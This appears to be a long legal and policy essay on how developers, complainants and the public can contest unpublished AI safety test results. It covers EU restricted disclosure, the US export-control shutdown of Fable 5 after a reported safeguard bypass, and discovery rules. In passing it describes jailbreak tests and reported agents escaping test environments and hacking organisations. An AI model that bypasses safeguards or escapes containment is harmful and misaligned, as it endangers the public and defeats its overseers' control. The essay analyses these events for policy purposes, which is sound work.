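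Under the regulation's fourth recital, the Commission considers for each document whether the developer's need to see it to defend itself is greater than the harm that disclosure might cause the supplier. The Commission can therefore disclose a document even if it is truly secret. If it decides to disclose a document despite the supplier's claim of confidentiality, it gives the supplier a week to object. If the supplier objects, the Commission can issue a reasoned decision to disclose, but must then wait at least another week before disclosing the document.

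These steps can take up much of the response period. If the Commission starts the process on the day it sends the preliminary findings, the developer could receive a disputed page two weeks later, with one week left of the minimum 21 days. The regulation does not pause the deadline, so the developer should ask for an extension as soon as it learns the page is in dispute.

### A rival's unpublished test

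Suppose a rival company used Alder's public service to test it in June. The rival tried 400 times to get Alder to help attack industrial control systems and succeeded 92 times (23%). It did not publish the test, but gave the Commission a report with the prompts, a new jailbreak, all the transcripts and a comparison with its own unreleased model. Alder's developer now faces a fine for weak safeguards.

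| Person | What they see | Whether they can rerun the test |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | If the findings cite the test, a redacted report, perhaps with "20–30%" in place of the exact figure. If not, probably nothing | No. They can only guess at the prompts and run something similar |
| Its outside lawyer | The full report, whether or not the findings cite it | Not personally, but the lawyer can ask the Commission for terms that let the expert do so |
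| Its outside technical expert | The same as the lawyer | Perhaps, if the expert can take the prompts and grading program away and run the right checkpoint without the developer seeing the prompts |

The rival has a good claim to keep the comparison with its own model secret, and Alder's developer doesn't need that comparison. Its claim to keep the 23% figure secret is weak, because the figure is about Alder and reveals almost nothing about the rival's business.

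The expert reads the 92 transcripts and finds that in 31 of them Alder refused and then added some general safety advice. The rival's grading program had counted these as help. The corrected figure is 61 out of 400, or about 15%. This correction is valuable to the defence, and the developer's staff would never have found it in the redacted report. But the expert can give the details only to the Commission and the other advisers, so the developer has to approve a response that it can't read in full.

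Rerunning the test is harder, because if the expert sends the prompts to Alder on the developer's servers, the developer's logs will record them and so disclose them to the client. The Commission can order a developer to switch off such logs for the Commission's own evaluations, but Article 8 gives an outside expert no such power. The expert could run Alder on separate hardware if the developer agreed to hand over the weights, or use a secure enclave, which would hide the prompts from the developer and the weights from the expert. It may be simplest to ask the Commission to repeat the test and put the new results on the file.

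All of this assumes that the rival gave the Commission the prompts. If it sent only a summary, that is all the expert can see. The Commission's powers to demand information concern a developer's compliance for its own models, so it probably couldn't force the rival to hand over a test of another developer's model. The developer should then argue that a result nobody can check deserves very little weight.

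The redactions may also hide less than they appear to. The rival sent its prompts through Alder's public service, so Alder may still have the conversations in its logs. If the redacted report gave the dates of the test, Alder's engineers might find them. The rival therefore has a reason to ask the Commission to redact the dates too.

### For and against restricted disclosure

The best argument for restricted disclosure is that it gets more evidence to the defence. A rival or an evaluator that expected its private tests to reach the developer's engineers would give the Commission less, or nothing. Without restricted disclosure, the Commission would also have to negotiate redactions for every document before anyone on the defence side could read it, and those redactions would remove some of the most useful passages. With it, outside advisers can read the whole file much sooner and look for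 evidence that the Commission missed or ignored. The Commission's 2023 procedural rules for the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large online platforms, use much the same arrangement.

The main objection is that it keeps out the people who know the model best. In the example, suppose an engineer at the developer knows that one of Alder's filters failed for nine days in June. If the rival tested during those days, the 23% reflects a fault that the developer has already fixed. The engineer would recognize this at once from the test dates, but she can't see them, and the outside expert who can doesn't know about the fault.

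The expert could ask the developer for a list of every change and fault in Alder's filters between April and August. That request is broad enough not to reveal when the rival ran its test. But it works only if the expert thinks to ask, and an outsider won't always know which questions matter. Good outside experts are also scarce and expensive, which would matter little to OpenAI but more to a small developer.

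Under Article 8(6), the advisers can also ask, within one week of getting access, for a version of a document that their client may read, or for permission to bring in more outside advisers. The Commission can agree only exceptionally, and only if the access is "indispensable" to the right to be heard. One week is very little time to read a large file and work out which dates or settings an engineer would need, and the standard is too strict for such facts. The Commission would do better to routinely give the developer the checkpoint, dates and settings of every cited test, and keep secret only the prompts and the rival's own results. The rival would lose some protection, because engineers could search the logs for its prompts, but a developer can hardly contest a test without knowing which version of its model the tester used.

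Secrecy could also leave customers at risk. If the rival's jailbreak works, Alder's engineers need it to repair the filter, but under restricted disclosure they won't see it. Even if the Commission showed it to them, Article 8(10) allows the developer to use documents from the file only for the case and related proceedings under the AI Act, not to repair a product. The Commission should therefore get the rival's consent to warn the developer separately, without waiting for the case to end.

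### The complainant's narrower right

A company that builds its own product on someone else's model is a downstream provider in EU law. Under Article 89(2) of the AI Act, it can complain to the AI Office that the model's developer has broken the rules. On its complaints page for downstream providers, the Commission asks complainants to explain why they qualify and to give enough information to assess the alleged breach, with supporting documents where possible.

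After that, the complainant has very little say. If the complaint led to proceedings and the Commission plans to close them without a decision against the developer, the complainant may first express its views under Article 6(1) of the regulation. It gets no access to the file and has no right to comment on the preliminary findings. If the Commission never opens proceedings, the complainant has no right to be heard under Article 6(1).

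Suppose a hospital software company complains that Alder leaks patient data. The developer replies with a test showing no leaks in 5,000 attempts, and the Commission decides to close the case. The company might know that the developer tested only in English, while the company's customers write in Polish. But the company can't point this out unless the Commission tells it about the test.

A complainant doesn't face a fine, so it has a weaker claim to see another company's secrets. But competition law treats complainants better than the AI rules do. They receive a redacted version of the Commission's objections to the other company, and if the Commission plans to reject their complaint, they can ask for the documents on which it based its provisional view. The AI rules could give complainants a short summary of the evidence before a case closes, with little burden on anyone.

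### The cases closest to opening

By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected the Commission to open cases against both companies that month or in January, over incidents that summer in which the companies' agents broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. A Commission spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

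Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that such requests are a preliminary step. The French technology site KultureGeek reported in *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) that the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic two requests each and got their replies on 24 November. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected European companies, and how the two developers had since changed their risk assessments.

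At this stage neither company has a right to see the Commission's file. Both had to answer the Commission without knowing what Hugging Face, other victims or outside evaluators may have told it, and they can be fined for a misleading reply. This is normal in an investigation, because a company that saw the evidence first could tailor its answers to match.

If the Commission issues preliminary findings, the companies will probably argue that the AI Act does not cover models still in testing. Some legal experts take that view, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The Italian site also quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules don't apply during testing but do once a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market. The companies can argue this point of law without seeing any secret documents.

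Developers would need the Commission's file to dispute the facts. Anthropic, for example, attributed its incidents to a misconfiguration at Irregular, its testing partner. If Irregular gave the Commission its records and claimed confidentiality, Anthropic's outside experts could normally read them in full. Anthropic's engineers could best judge whether the records match what Claude did, but they would get only redacted copies of the records the findings cited.

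## Government action on undisclosed findings

EU rules require the Commission to show a developer at least a redacted version of the evidence it cites before imposing a fine. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models less than a day after officials heard of a weakness in one of them. Anthropic says it received only oral evidence. US export law gave the company little right to further evidence.

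### The launch and the shutdown of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was the public version, with strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government about the launch several times and that officials had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

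American and British government testers had tried to break the safeguards before the launch. According to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), the head of AISI's red team (staff who attack a system to find its weaknesses) posted on 9 June that they had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous tasks. Anthropic says that nobody had completed one, which is consistent with the post.

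The finding that led to the shutdown came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power. On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it is unclear whether Amazon ran its tests on its own initiative or because the White House asked.

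The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., cited a "national security threat" without further details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A source told Nolan that Anthropic had not heard of any such threat before, which is hard to reconcile with the official's account of hours of talks.

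Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies and a regulation on items that could reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that he did not identify any military-intelligence use that the models made possible.

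### The administration's account and Anthropic's

The next day, White House adviser David Sacks gave the administration's account on X. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a way past the safeguards that separate Fable 5 from Mythos 5's unrestricted cyber capabilities. He said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. The government then imposed the control "reluctantly", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks described the flaw as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon".

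Other officials blamed Anthropic's attitude. One source told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official called the company's reaction "recklessness".

The administration had a reasonable case for caution. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Amazon had found a gap in the model's safeguards within two days of the launch, and it had little reason to exaggerate because it had a financial interest in Anthropic's success. If officials had waited and been wrong, attackers might have used the model against banks or hospitals.

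On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only "verbal evidence of a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". It said it had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, and had found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same level of capability. It added that no safeguard in the industry resists every jailbreak, so applying this standard to all developers would stop nearly all new releases.

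Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also showed the report to Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, who told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report. Her view carries some weight, although Anthropic chose her to see it.

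Anthropic therefore had some information, but it had to guess which evidence the government was relying on and whether there was more. Nolan writes that Semafor reported officials' suspicion that a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass, but could not establish what the suspicion was based on. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with it. If the suspicion influenced the decision, Anthropic was arguing about minor software flaws while officials were worried about a Chinese-linked group using the bypass.

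Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, later told a House committee that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that when asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. If CAISI had written up its assessment before the letter went out, the department could have shown it to Anthropic. Otherwise, the department was probably relying heavily on Amazon's work.

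### New safeguards and the end of the controls

Senior technical staff from Anthropic went to Washington that weekend, and over the next two weeks the company reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that three less capable models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

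If these results are right, Amazon found a real gap in the safeguards but nothing that attackers couldn't already get elsewhere. The government could reply that a gap matters even if its first known use is harmless, because the same method might work on more dangerous tasks. Anthropic says this gap didn't expose any capability unique to Mythos, but AISI's progress towards a universal jailbreak still gave officials some reason to worry.

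Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. Johnson's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* gives the figure as 99.9%, which would mean a tenth as many failures as 99%.

CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". If they thought that about the old safeguards too, the order of 12 June is harder to justify. But this is Anthropic's summary of a government test, and a reader would need CAISI's own report to know what its researchers tried and how often they succeeded.

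The department lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and wrote that talks had "yielded significant progress" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On 30 June, he lifted the remaining controls on both models, and public access to Fable 5 returned the next day. He wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, 2026).

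The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* says the department can reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks its commitments. Those commitments include working with the government on security protocols for future models and reporting malicious activity. Anthropic therefore has a continuing reason to satisfy officials, even about models unrelated to Amazon's report.

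### The confidential federal framework

On 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's letter, the administration issued an executive order on advanced AI and security. It told federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Developers and officials would also choose "trusted partners" for early access. The order provided for a clearinghouse where agencies would share information on software vulnerabilities.

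The White House finished its framework for testing AI models by the start of August but has not published it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the administration nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even disclose whether a company took part. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds for models are classified. The framework document is unclassified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft, so the largest developers know more about what the government expects than smaller competitors do.

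The framework is legally voluntary, but companies have good reason to take part. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". An administration official told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the government first. In late June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the White House's request, but objected to making this kind of process the long-term default. Altman later called the government's review of Astra "productive".

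Taking part in government testing doesn't guarantee a smooth release. Anthropic let the government test Fable 5's safeguards before launch and still received the letter three days later. A developer can't easily prepare for a decision without knowing which result would trigger it.

Some arguments favor keeping the framework private. Semafor argues that the science is too immature for anyone to certify a model as safe, so the government isn't hiding a reliable test. On this view, the main benefit is a head start on new cyber capabilities, which a government would want to keep to itself. Developers might also train their models to pass a published test.

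The same article acknowledges the objection that governments don't approve medicines or test cars by secret methods. The Center for Democracy and Technology has asked the White House to publish the framework, and a lawsuit seeks its release. Officials could reconcile the two positions by keeping the test questions classified while publishing who makes a decision, how long it takes and how a developer can contest it. Publishing those details wouldn't help a developer cheat or an attacker find a target.

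By early December the framework was still voluntary, and neither the White House Accord nor the FRONTIER Act had made testing mandatory.

### Three reasons for secrecy

A government might act on findings without disclosing them because the danger is urgent, describing the flaw would spread knowledge of it, and sources would stop talking if the government exposed them. If all three reasons hold, the government should act immediately and explain little.

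Urgency was a serious concern in June, but it only justified acting before giving an explanation. An attacker can use a bypass the same day they learn of it, while a classifier takes time to train. Taking the models offline removes the danger while the two sides argue. Once the models were down, officials could have confirmed in one sentence whether Amazon's report was the basis for the order.

The order was also poorly suited to the emergency. It barred a software engineer in Canada from using Fable 5, but its terms would have let an American criminal keep using it. The government could answer that export law was the fastest power it had and that this law applies only to foreigners. The shutdown also cut off British hospitals, companies and researchers that, according to a British MP, had been using Fable 5, and security teams lost a tool for finding flaws in their own systems.

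Publishing Amazon's prompts could spread the method, which is a good reason to keep them from the public, as with any jailbreak. But secrecy protects much less if other models can already do the same thing, as Anthropic claims. Anthropic described the technique in general terms that evening, so it presumably saw little danger in doing so. Because Anthropic wants its model back online, it has a reason to play down the danger, so someone else should assess it.

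Amazon had a reason to want confidentiality, since it was reporting on a company it had invested in. It told reporters that it does not disclose the details of its discussions with governments. If companies expect officials to name them, some will not report the next flaw they find. Yet the government can usually pass on a finding without naming its source. If the letter rested on the government's own evaluation, as Kessler testified, the government could have disclosed that evaluation without exposing an outside source.

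If officials had learned of Chinese use of the bypass from intercepted messages, even a brief summary might have revealed the interception. This is probably the best reason for withholding evidence from Anthropic, but no official has publicly confirmed that such evidence existed.

The government also gets information from developers, and abrupt action may make them more guarded. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage laboratories from being open with officials about their models. A developer that expects a private report to lead to a 90-minute ultimatum might consult its lawyers before contacting officials.

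### Keeping a finding from the public or from the developer

Most of these reasons apply to the public, not the developer. Anthropic had to know how the bypass worked to train a classifier against it, so withholding the method from the company would have prolonged the danger that justified the order. Security researchers usually tell the manufacturer about a software flaw first and publish it once users have had time to install the fix.

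The table suggests who should get what in a case like Fable 5.

| Information | The developer | The public during the emergency | The public after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, version and date of the test | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prompts and transcripts | Yes, immediately | No | Only if they no longer help attackers |
| What the bypass made possible, and whether other models can do it | In full | In broad terms | In more detail |
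| Who found it | Not necessarily, but any financial interest in the outcome | No | If the source agrees |
| Intelligence about attackers | A summary, or more for cleared staff | No | Perhaps years later |
| What would end the restriction | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Officials have no good security reason to hide the conditions for ending the restriction. Telling Anthropic, for example, that it had to block the technique in 99% of attempts would not help anyone carry out an attack. On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked for these conditions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether Anthropic had received the factual basis for the order and a chance to fix the problem.

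The government has a better reason to keep evidence from a developer if it suspects the developer. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" on the theory that the company might sabotage its own models. In the Fable 5 case, nobody accused Anthropic of wanting the bypass to work, and Sacks wrote that the administration hoped the company would fix the flaw.

### What American law requires

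The Export Control Reform Act exempts the Commerce Department's export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on public notice and hearings. It also exempts them from the provisions under which courts normally check whether an agency considered the evidence and gave adequate reasons.

The department used an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and notifies one company that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the government regularly uses these letters for computer chips and doesn't publish them, but had never issued one this broad. Kessler said no interagency review took place because the law did not require one.

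A company can still argue that the department exceeded its powers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that three of the department's advisory opinions treat remote use of cloud software as outside the export rules. A Fable 5 user receives answers to prompts but not the model's weights or code. Rozenshtein nevertheless finds the legal basis plausible on its face, partly because dangerous answers might themselves count as controlled technology.

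Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, made this kind of argument in a lawsuit on 23 June, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). The department lifted the controls a week later, so the court may have little left to decide. Legion could respond that the department has reserved the right to reimpose them.

The Constitution's guarantee of due process also applies. The leading case on secret evidence is *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, had bought four wind-farm companies in Oregon near a Navy training site. After the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases for security risks, examined the deal, President Obama ordered Ralls to sell. Neither CFIUS nor the president showed Ralls the evidence.

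The federal appeals court in Washington held that this violated due process. The government had to notify Ralls of the action, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond. It did not have to show classified evidence, and the court did not review whether the President was right about the risk.

Under *Ralls*, Anthropic could have demanded a copy of Amazon's report from the government, because the report came from a private company and was probably unclassified. Anthropic could also have demanded any unclassified CAISI assessment, but not intercepted messages.

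The government could reply that a licence requirement may not take away anything the Constitution protects, because courts have long held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries. Ralls, by contrast, already owned the wind farms. Anthropic could respond that the order also interrupted existing contracts and barred its own employees in the United States from their work. The government could also reply that in a real emergency it can act first and hold the hearing later. A court might then accept the two weeks of talks as enough of a hearing, since the two sides reviewed Amazon's report together.

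A ruling in August gives Anthropic some support. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic was due a hearing before the Pentagon imposed its supply-chain measures, and that the government had shown no urgency that would justify skipping it. The court described the government's evidence as "slim". The government's entire rationale was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify.

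The Fable 5 order would be easier to defend because officials had a specific technical finding about a model released that week, while the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic had gone on for months. But the August ruling makes it harder for the government to argue that citing national security is enough without evidence of urgency.

### Kadi II and special advocates

European courts look more closely at the secret evidence. *Kadi II* (2013) concerned Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU had frozen after the United Nations listed him as a supporter of terrorism. The Court of Justice of the EU held that the authorities must give the person their reasons and the evidence they rely on, and must prove at least one of those reasons if he contests them. The court found most of the allegations against Kadi detailed enough to answer, but none was supported by evidence.

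If the authorities want to keep evidence from the person for security reasons, the court reads it and decides whether the secrecy is justified. If it isn't, and the authorities still refuse to disclose the evidence, the court ignores it. If the secrecy is justified, the court looks for a substitute, such as a summary, and considers how much weight to give evidence the person could not answer. The authorities can freeze assets without warning, since the owner would otherwise move the money, but they must then give their reasons for the freeze.

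*Kadi II* doesn't bind the United States, but if the European Commission had restricted Fable 5 on the same evidence, it could probably have acted on 12 June without a hearing. Afterwards, "national security threat" would have been too vague as a reason, while "an outside tester bypassed the model's cyber safeguards on 11 June" might have been specific enough. If Anthropic had then submitted its tests of other models, the Commission would have needed evidence to answer them. It could not have relied on Chinese use of the bypass without showing the judges some proof.

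The United Kingdom uses special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who represent a person in closed hearings that the person and their own lawyers cannot attend. Parliament introduced them for immigration cases in 1997 and extended them to most civil cases in 2013. A special advocate can talk freely with the person before reading the secret evidence, but normally needs the court's permission to discuss the case with them afterwards. British courts have held that people facing severe restrictions on their liberty must at least learn enough about the allegations to give useful instructions.

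A special advocate could have asked officials why they suspected a Chinese-linked group and argued that the evidence was weak. She would have been much less useful on the bypass, because she could not have asked Anthropic's engineers whether other models could do the same, and they could not have fixed a flaw she was forbidden to describe.

The British case of *Bank Mellat* (2013) is a closer match for Anthropic's complaint. The Treasury had barred British financial firms from dealing with one Iranian bank because of concerns about nuclear proliferation. The UK Supreme Court struck the measure down because the Treasury had not let the bank respond beforehand and had no rational reason to single it out when the risk was common to Iranian banks. The judges also held a closed hearing at the Treasury's request and concluded that the secret material made no difference.

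On the Fable 5 facts, the administration would argue that it had a reason to treat Anthropic differently because Mythos is more capable than its rivals. Anthropic would respond that the capability in Amazon's report was common. A court would have to decide whether to compare the models' most dangerous capabilities or only the capability Amazon elicited.

### Four remedies

The cheapest remedy is a written summary, sent with the order or within a day of it. This invented example does not reveal the method:

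> On 11 June an outside tester bypassed Fable 5's cyber safeguards, and the model found six vulnerabilities in test software and wrote an exploit for one. We repeated this in 9 of 10 attempts. We have not yet checked whether other public models can do the same. We are concerned the method may also work on more dangerous tasks. We will end the restriction when the method succeeds in fewer than 1% of attempts.

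Anthropic could have answered this by testing other models and trying the method on more dangerous tasks. The admission that nobody had checked other models would also have mattered to Congress and customers. However, a summary depends on the honesty of the official who writes it, and Anthropic would still need the prompts to repair the safeguards.

Cleared representatives can see evidence too sensitive for a summary. This would have been unusually easy with Anthropic, because the Pentagon had granted it a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. If that clearance was still valid in June, a few cleared engineers could have read a classified report and started on a fix. Cleared engineers understand the model much better than a special advocate would. But because they work for the company, the government might reasonably show them the technical evidence and let only an outside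 lawyer see information about its sources. A small developer may have no cleared staff, and getting a clearance can take far longer than an emergency lasts.

A neutral tester could address the two sides' disagreement by trying the method on Fable 5 and several other models, with the same tasks and number of attempts for each. If the method worked about equally often on every model, the case for restricting only Anthropic would be much weaker. The tester could also check the claim that the fix blocks "over 99%" of attempts. If none of 300 attempts succeeded after the fix, the tester could be 95% confident that the true bypass rate was below about 1%. Confirming a 99.9% block rate with the same confidence would take about 3,000 attempts with no successes.

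CAISI has the skills to run the test, but it is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. AISI would be more independent, though some American officials might not want a foreign government to settle the matter. A private evaluator would need to be independent of both Anthropic and Amazon. A test this narrow would probably take only a few days, so the model could stay offline during it.

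A prompt hearing after emergency action would let someone end a mistaken order. When a federal judge issues an emergency order without hearing the other side, it normally expires after 14 days. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days and had no expiry date. Companies can generally appeal export decisions to the under secretary, but the under secretary is unlikely to overrule a letter signed by his boss. Congress could require a hearing before a judge or an independent panel within five working days. The restriction would then end unless the government showed that the danger was probably real.

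A five-day deadline might force the government to choose between exposing a source and letting a dangerous model return. The panel could avoid this by reading the secret evidence itself, as the EU's judges can. If a retest was still running, the panel could extend the restriction once, by a week. Under these rules, Anthropic would have had an independent decision by about 26 June, the day Lutnick first eased the controls.

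## How claimants and the public contest unpublished results

Anthropic could send staff to Washington to review the evidence against it, but a bereaved parent or a journalist who doubts a developer's claim that its model passed its safety tests has no comparable access. In the United States, they can sue and demand the records, ask the government for its copies, or complain to a regulator.

### Discovery

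Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant records that the other requests. Under Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party can request anything relevant to a claim or defence, unless it is privileged (such as a lawyer's advice) or the burden of producing it would be out of proportion to the case. Evaluation results have no special protection.

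Claimants usually have to write their complaint before they see any internal records, and a federal court will dismiss it if the claim isn't plausible. Even a state government can face this problem. In a complaint against OpenAI, Florida's Attorney General claimed personal knowledge only of the company's public statements and alleged everything else "upon information and belief".

The wording of a discovery request matters a lot, as it does for the Commission's requests to developers. A claimant should ask for every run on every checkpoint between two dates, the transcripts, and any messages about leaving a run out. The developer can object that this is too much work, and the judge then decides.

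In copyright litigation against OpenAI in New York, news organisations wanted 120 million ChatGPT logs and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample for keywords and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. As Lee (2026) explains in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected this proposal in November 2025, and a district judge upheld her order in January. The other conversations were also relevant because they might show whether ChatGPT competes with the news organisations.

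The same reasoning could help someone seeking safety tests. The first search OpenAI ran for METR and Redwood also missed most of the relevant activity. The investigators could only ask for the rest, but a court can order a company to produce it.

In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more pools of logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026). She also found that the witness OpenAI chose to testify on its behalf was not properly prepared. In a lawsuit over safety, a claimant could question the company's witness about who ran a test and who saw the score.

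### Protective orders

A protective order limits who may read the records and what they may do with them. Many orders have a stricter tier for records that only outside lawyers and approved experts can read, much like restricted disclosure in the EU. A parent who sues over a model's behaviour might therefore never see the test results that decide the case.

Protective orders also make it harder for a company to refuse disclosure. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected OpenAI's privacy objection because the company had not explained how users were at risk when a protective order was already in place.

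Protective orders usually restrict the use of records to the case. A claimant's lawyer who reads a test showing that a current model still encourages self-harm therefore can't warn parents outside the case without permission, and if the case settles, the test may stay secret. Other claimants can sometimes get the same material. In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to give the copyright plaintiffs testimony from Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits*, 2026).

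### Late evidence in court

Suppose a hospital sues the developer of Alder over a cyberattack and requests all tests of Alder's cyber safeguards. The developer produces 12, and a year later an engineer finds a thirteenth. If leaving it out made the earlier answer materially incomplete, Rule 26(e) requires the developer to send it "in a timely manner," even if the hospital doesn't ask again.

If the thirteenth test helps the developer, but the developer sends it only two weeks before trial, Rule 37(c)(1) bars the developer from using it unless the delay was "substantially justified" or harmless. The developer normally has to prove this. The engineer's honest discovery might justify the delay if the original search was careful. The delay would be harmless if the hospital's expert had already analysed the same data. But two weeks is probably too short for an expert to rerun a cyber test, so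 the judge might exclude the test or postpone the trial.

The rule bars only the late party from using the material, so the hospital could still use the thirteenth test if it damages the developer's case. The judge can also make the developer pay the hospital's costs, tell the jury about the late disclosure, or in serious cases treat a disputed fact as proved. The EU's procedure for fines gives less guidance on late evidence.

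State courts have their own rules. In California, a party normally has to ask again for information the other side acquired after its first answer, so a claimant who forgets to ask could miss a test run after that answer.

### Authenticating records for a jury

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 901, whoever offers a record must produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what they claim. If the record is a log, an engineer could testify that she saved it, or an expert could explain how the logging system works and why its output is accurate. The standard is low, and the other side can still argue that the record is fake.

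Rule 902 lets a party replace that live testimony with a written certificate from a qualified person. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates, and Rule 902(14) covers copies of digital files, which experts usually verify by comparing hashes. The party must give its opponent notice and a fair chance to challenge the certificate.

Claimants can often authenticate files from the developer more easily, because many courts treat a company's production of its own document as strong evidence that it is genuine. An anonymous transcript is harder to authenticate, and if its author won't testify, the claimant's best option is to use it to write a precise discovery request for the original log.

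Even an authenticated record may be inadmissible for other reasons, and the other side can still dispute its accuracy.

### Lawsuits over ChatGPT's safety

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, are suing OpenAI in a California state court. In their amended complaint, they allege that OpenAI rushed the release of GPT-4o in May 2024 because of competition. They also allege that OpenAI removed suicide prevention from its list of disallowed content in February 2025, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI under fire for seeking guest list of teen suicide victim's memorial* (2025). OpenAI responded that teenagers' wellbeing is a top priority and pointed to safeguards such as crisis hotlines.

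The tests from the weeks before the launch would be obvious evidence on the first allegation, but as of early December 2026 no court appears to have publicly ordered OpenAI to produce them, and the allegations remain unproven. OpenAI has in turn demanded that the family provide a list of people who attended Adam's memorial, along with videos, photographs and eulogies. The family's lawyers called this harassment. Other claimants can expect discovery to reach their private lives too.

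The *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists Raine among several ChatGPT injury cases in California. Coordination puts related cases before one judge, who could settle a dispute over test records for all of them. A single ruling would save claimants money, but an unfavourable one could hurt every case.

A federal case has gone further on publication. In February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The province, a school district and individual claimants sued OpenAI in California. They allege that OpenAI closed Van Rootselaar's first account in June 2025 over violent content but failed to warn the police. OpenAI says the conversations did not meet its threshold of an "imminent and credible" risk.

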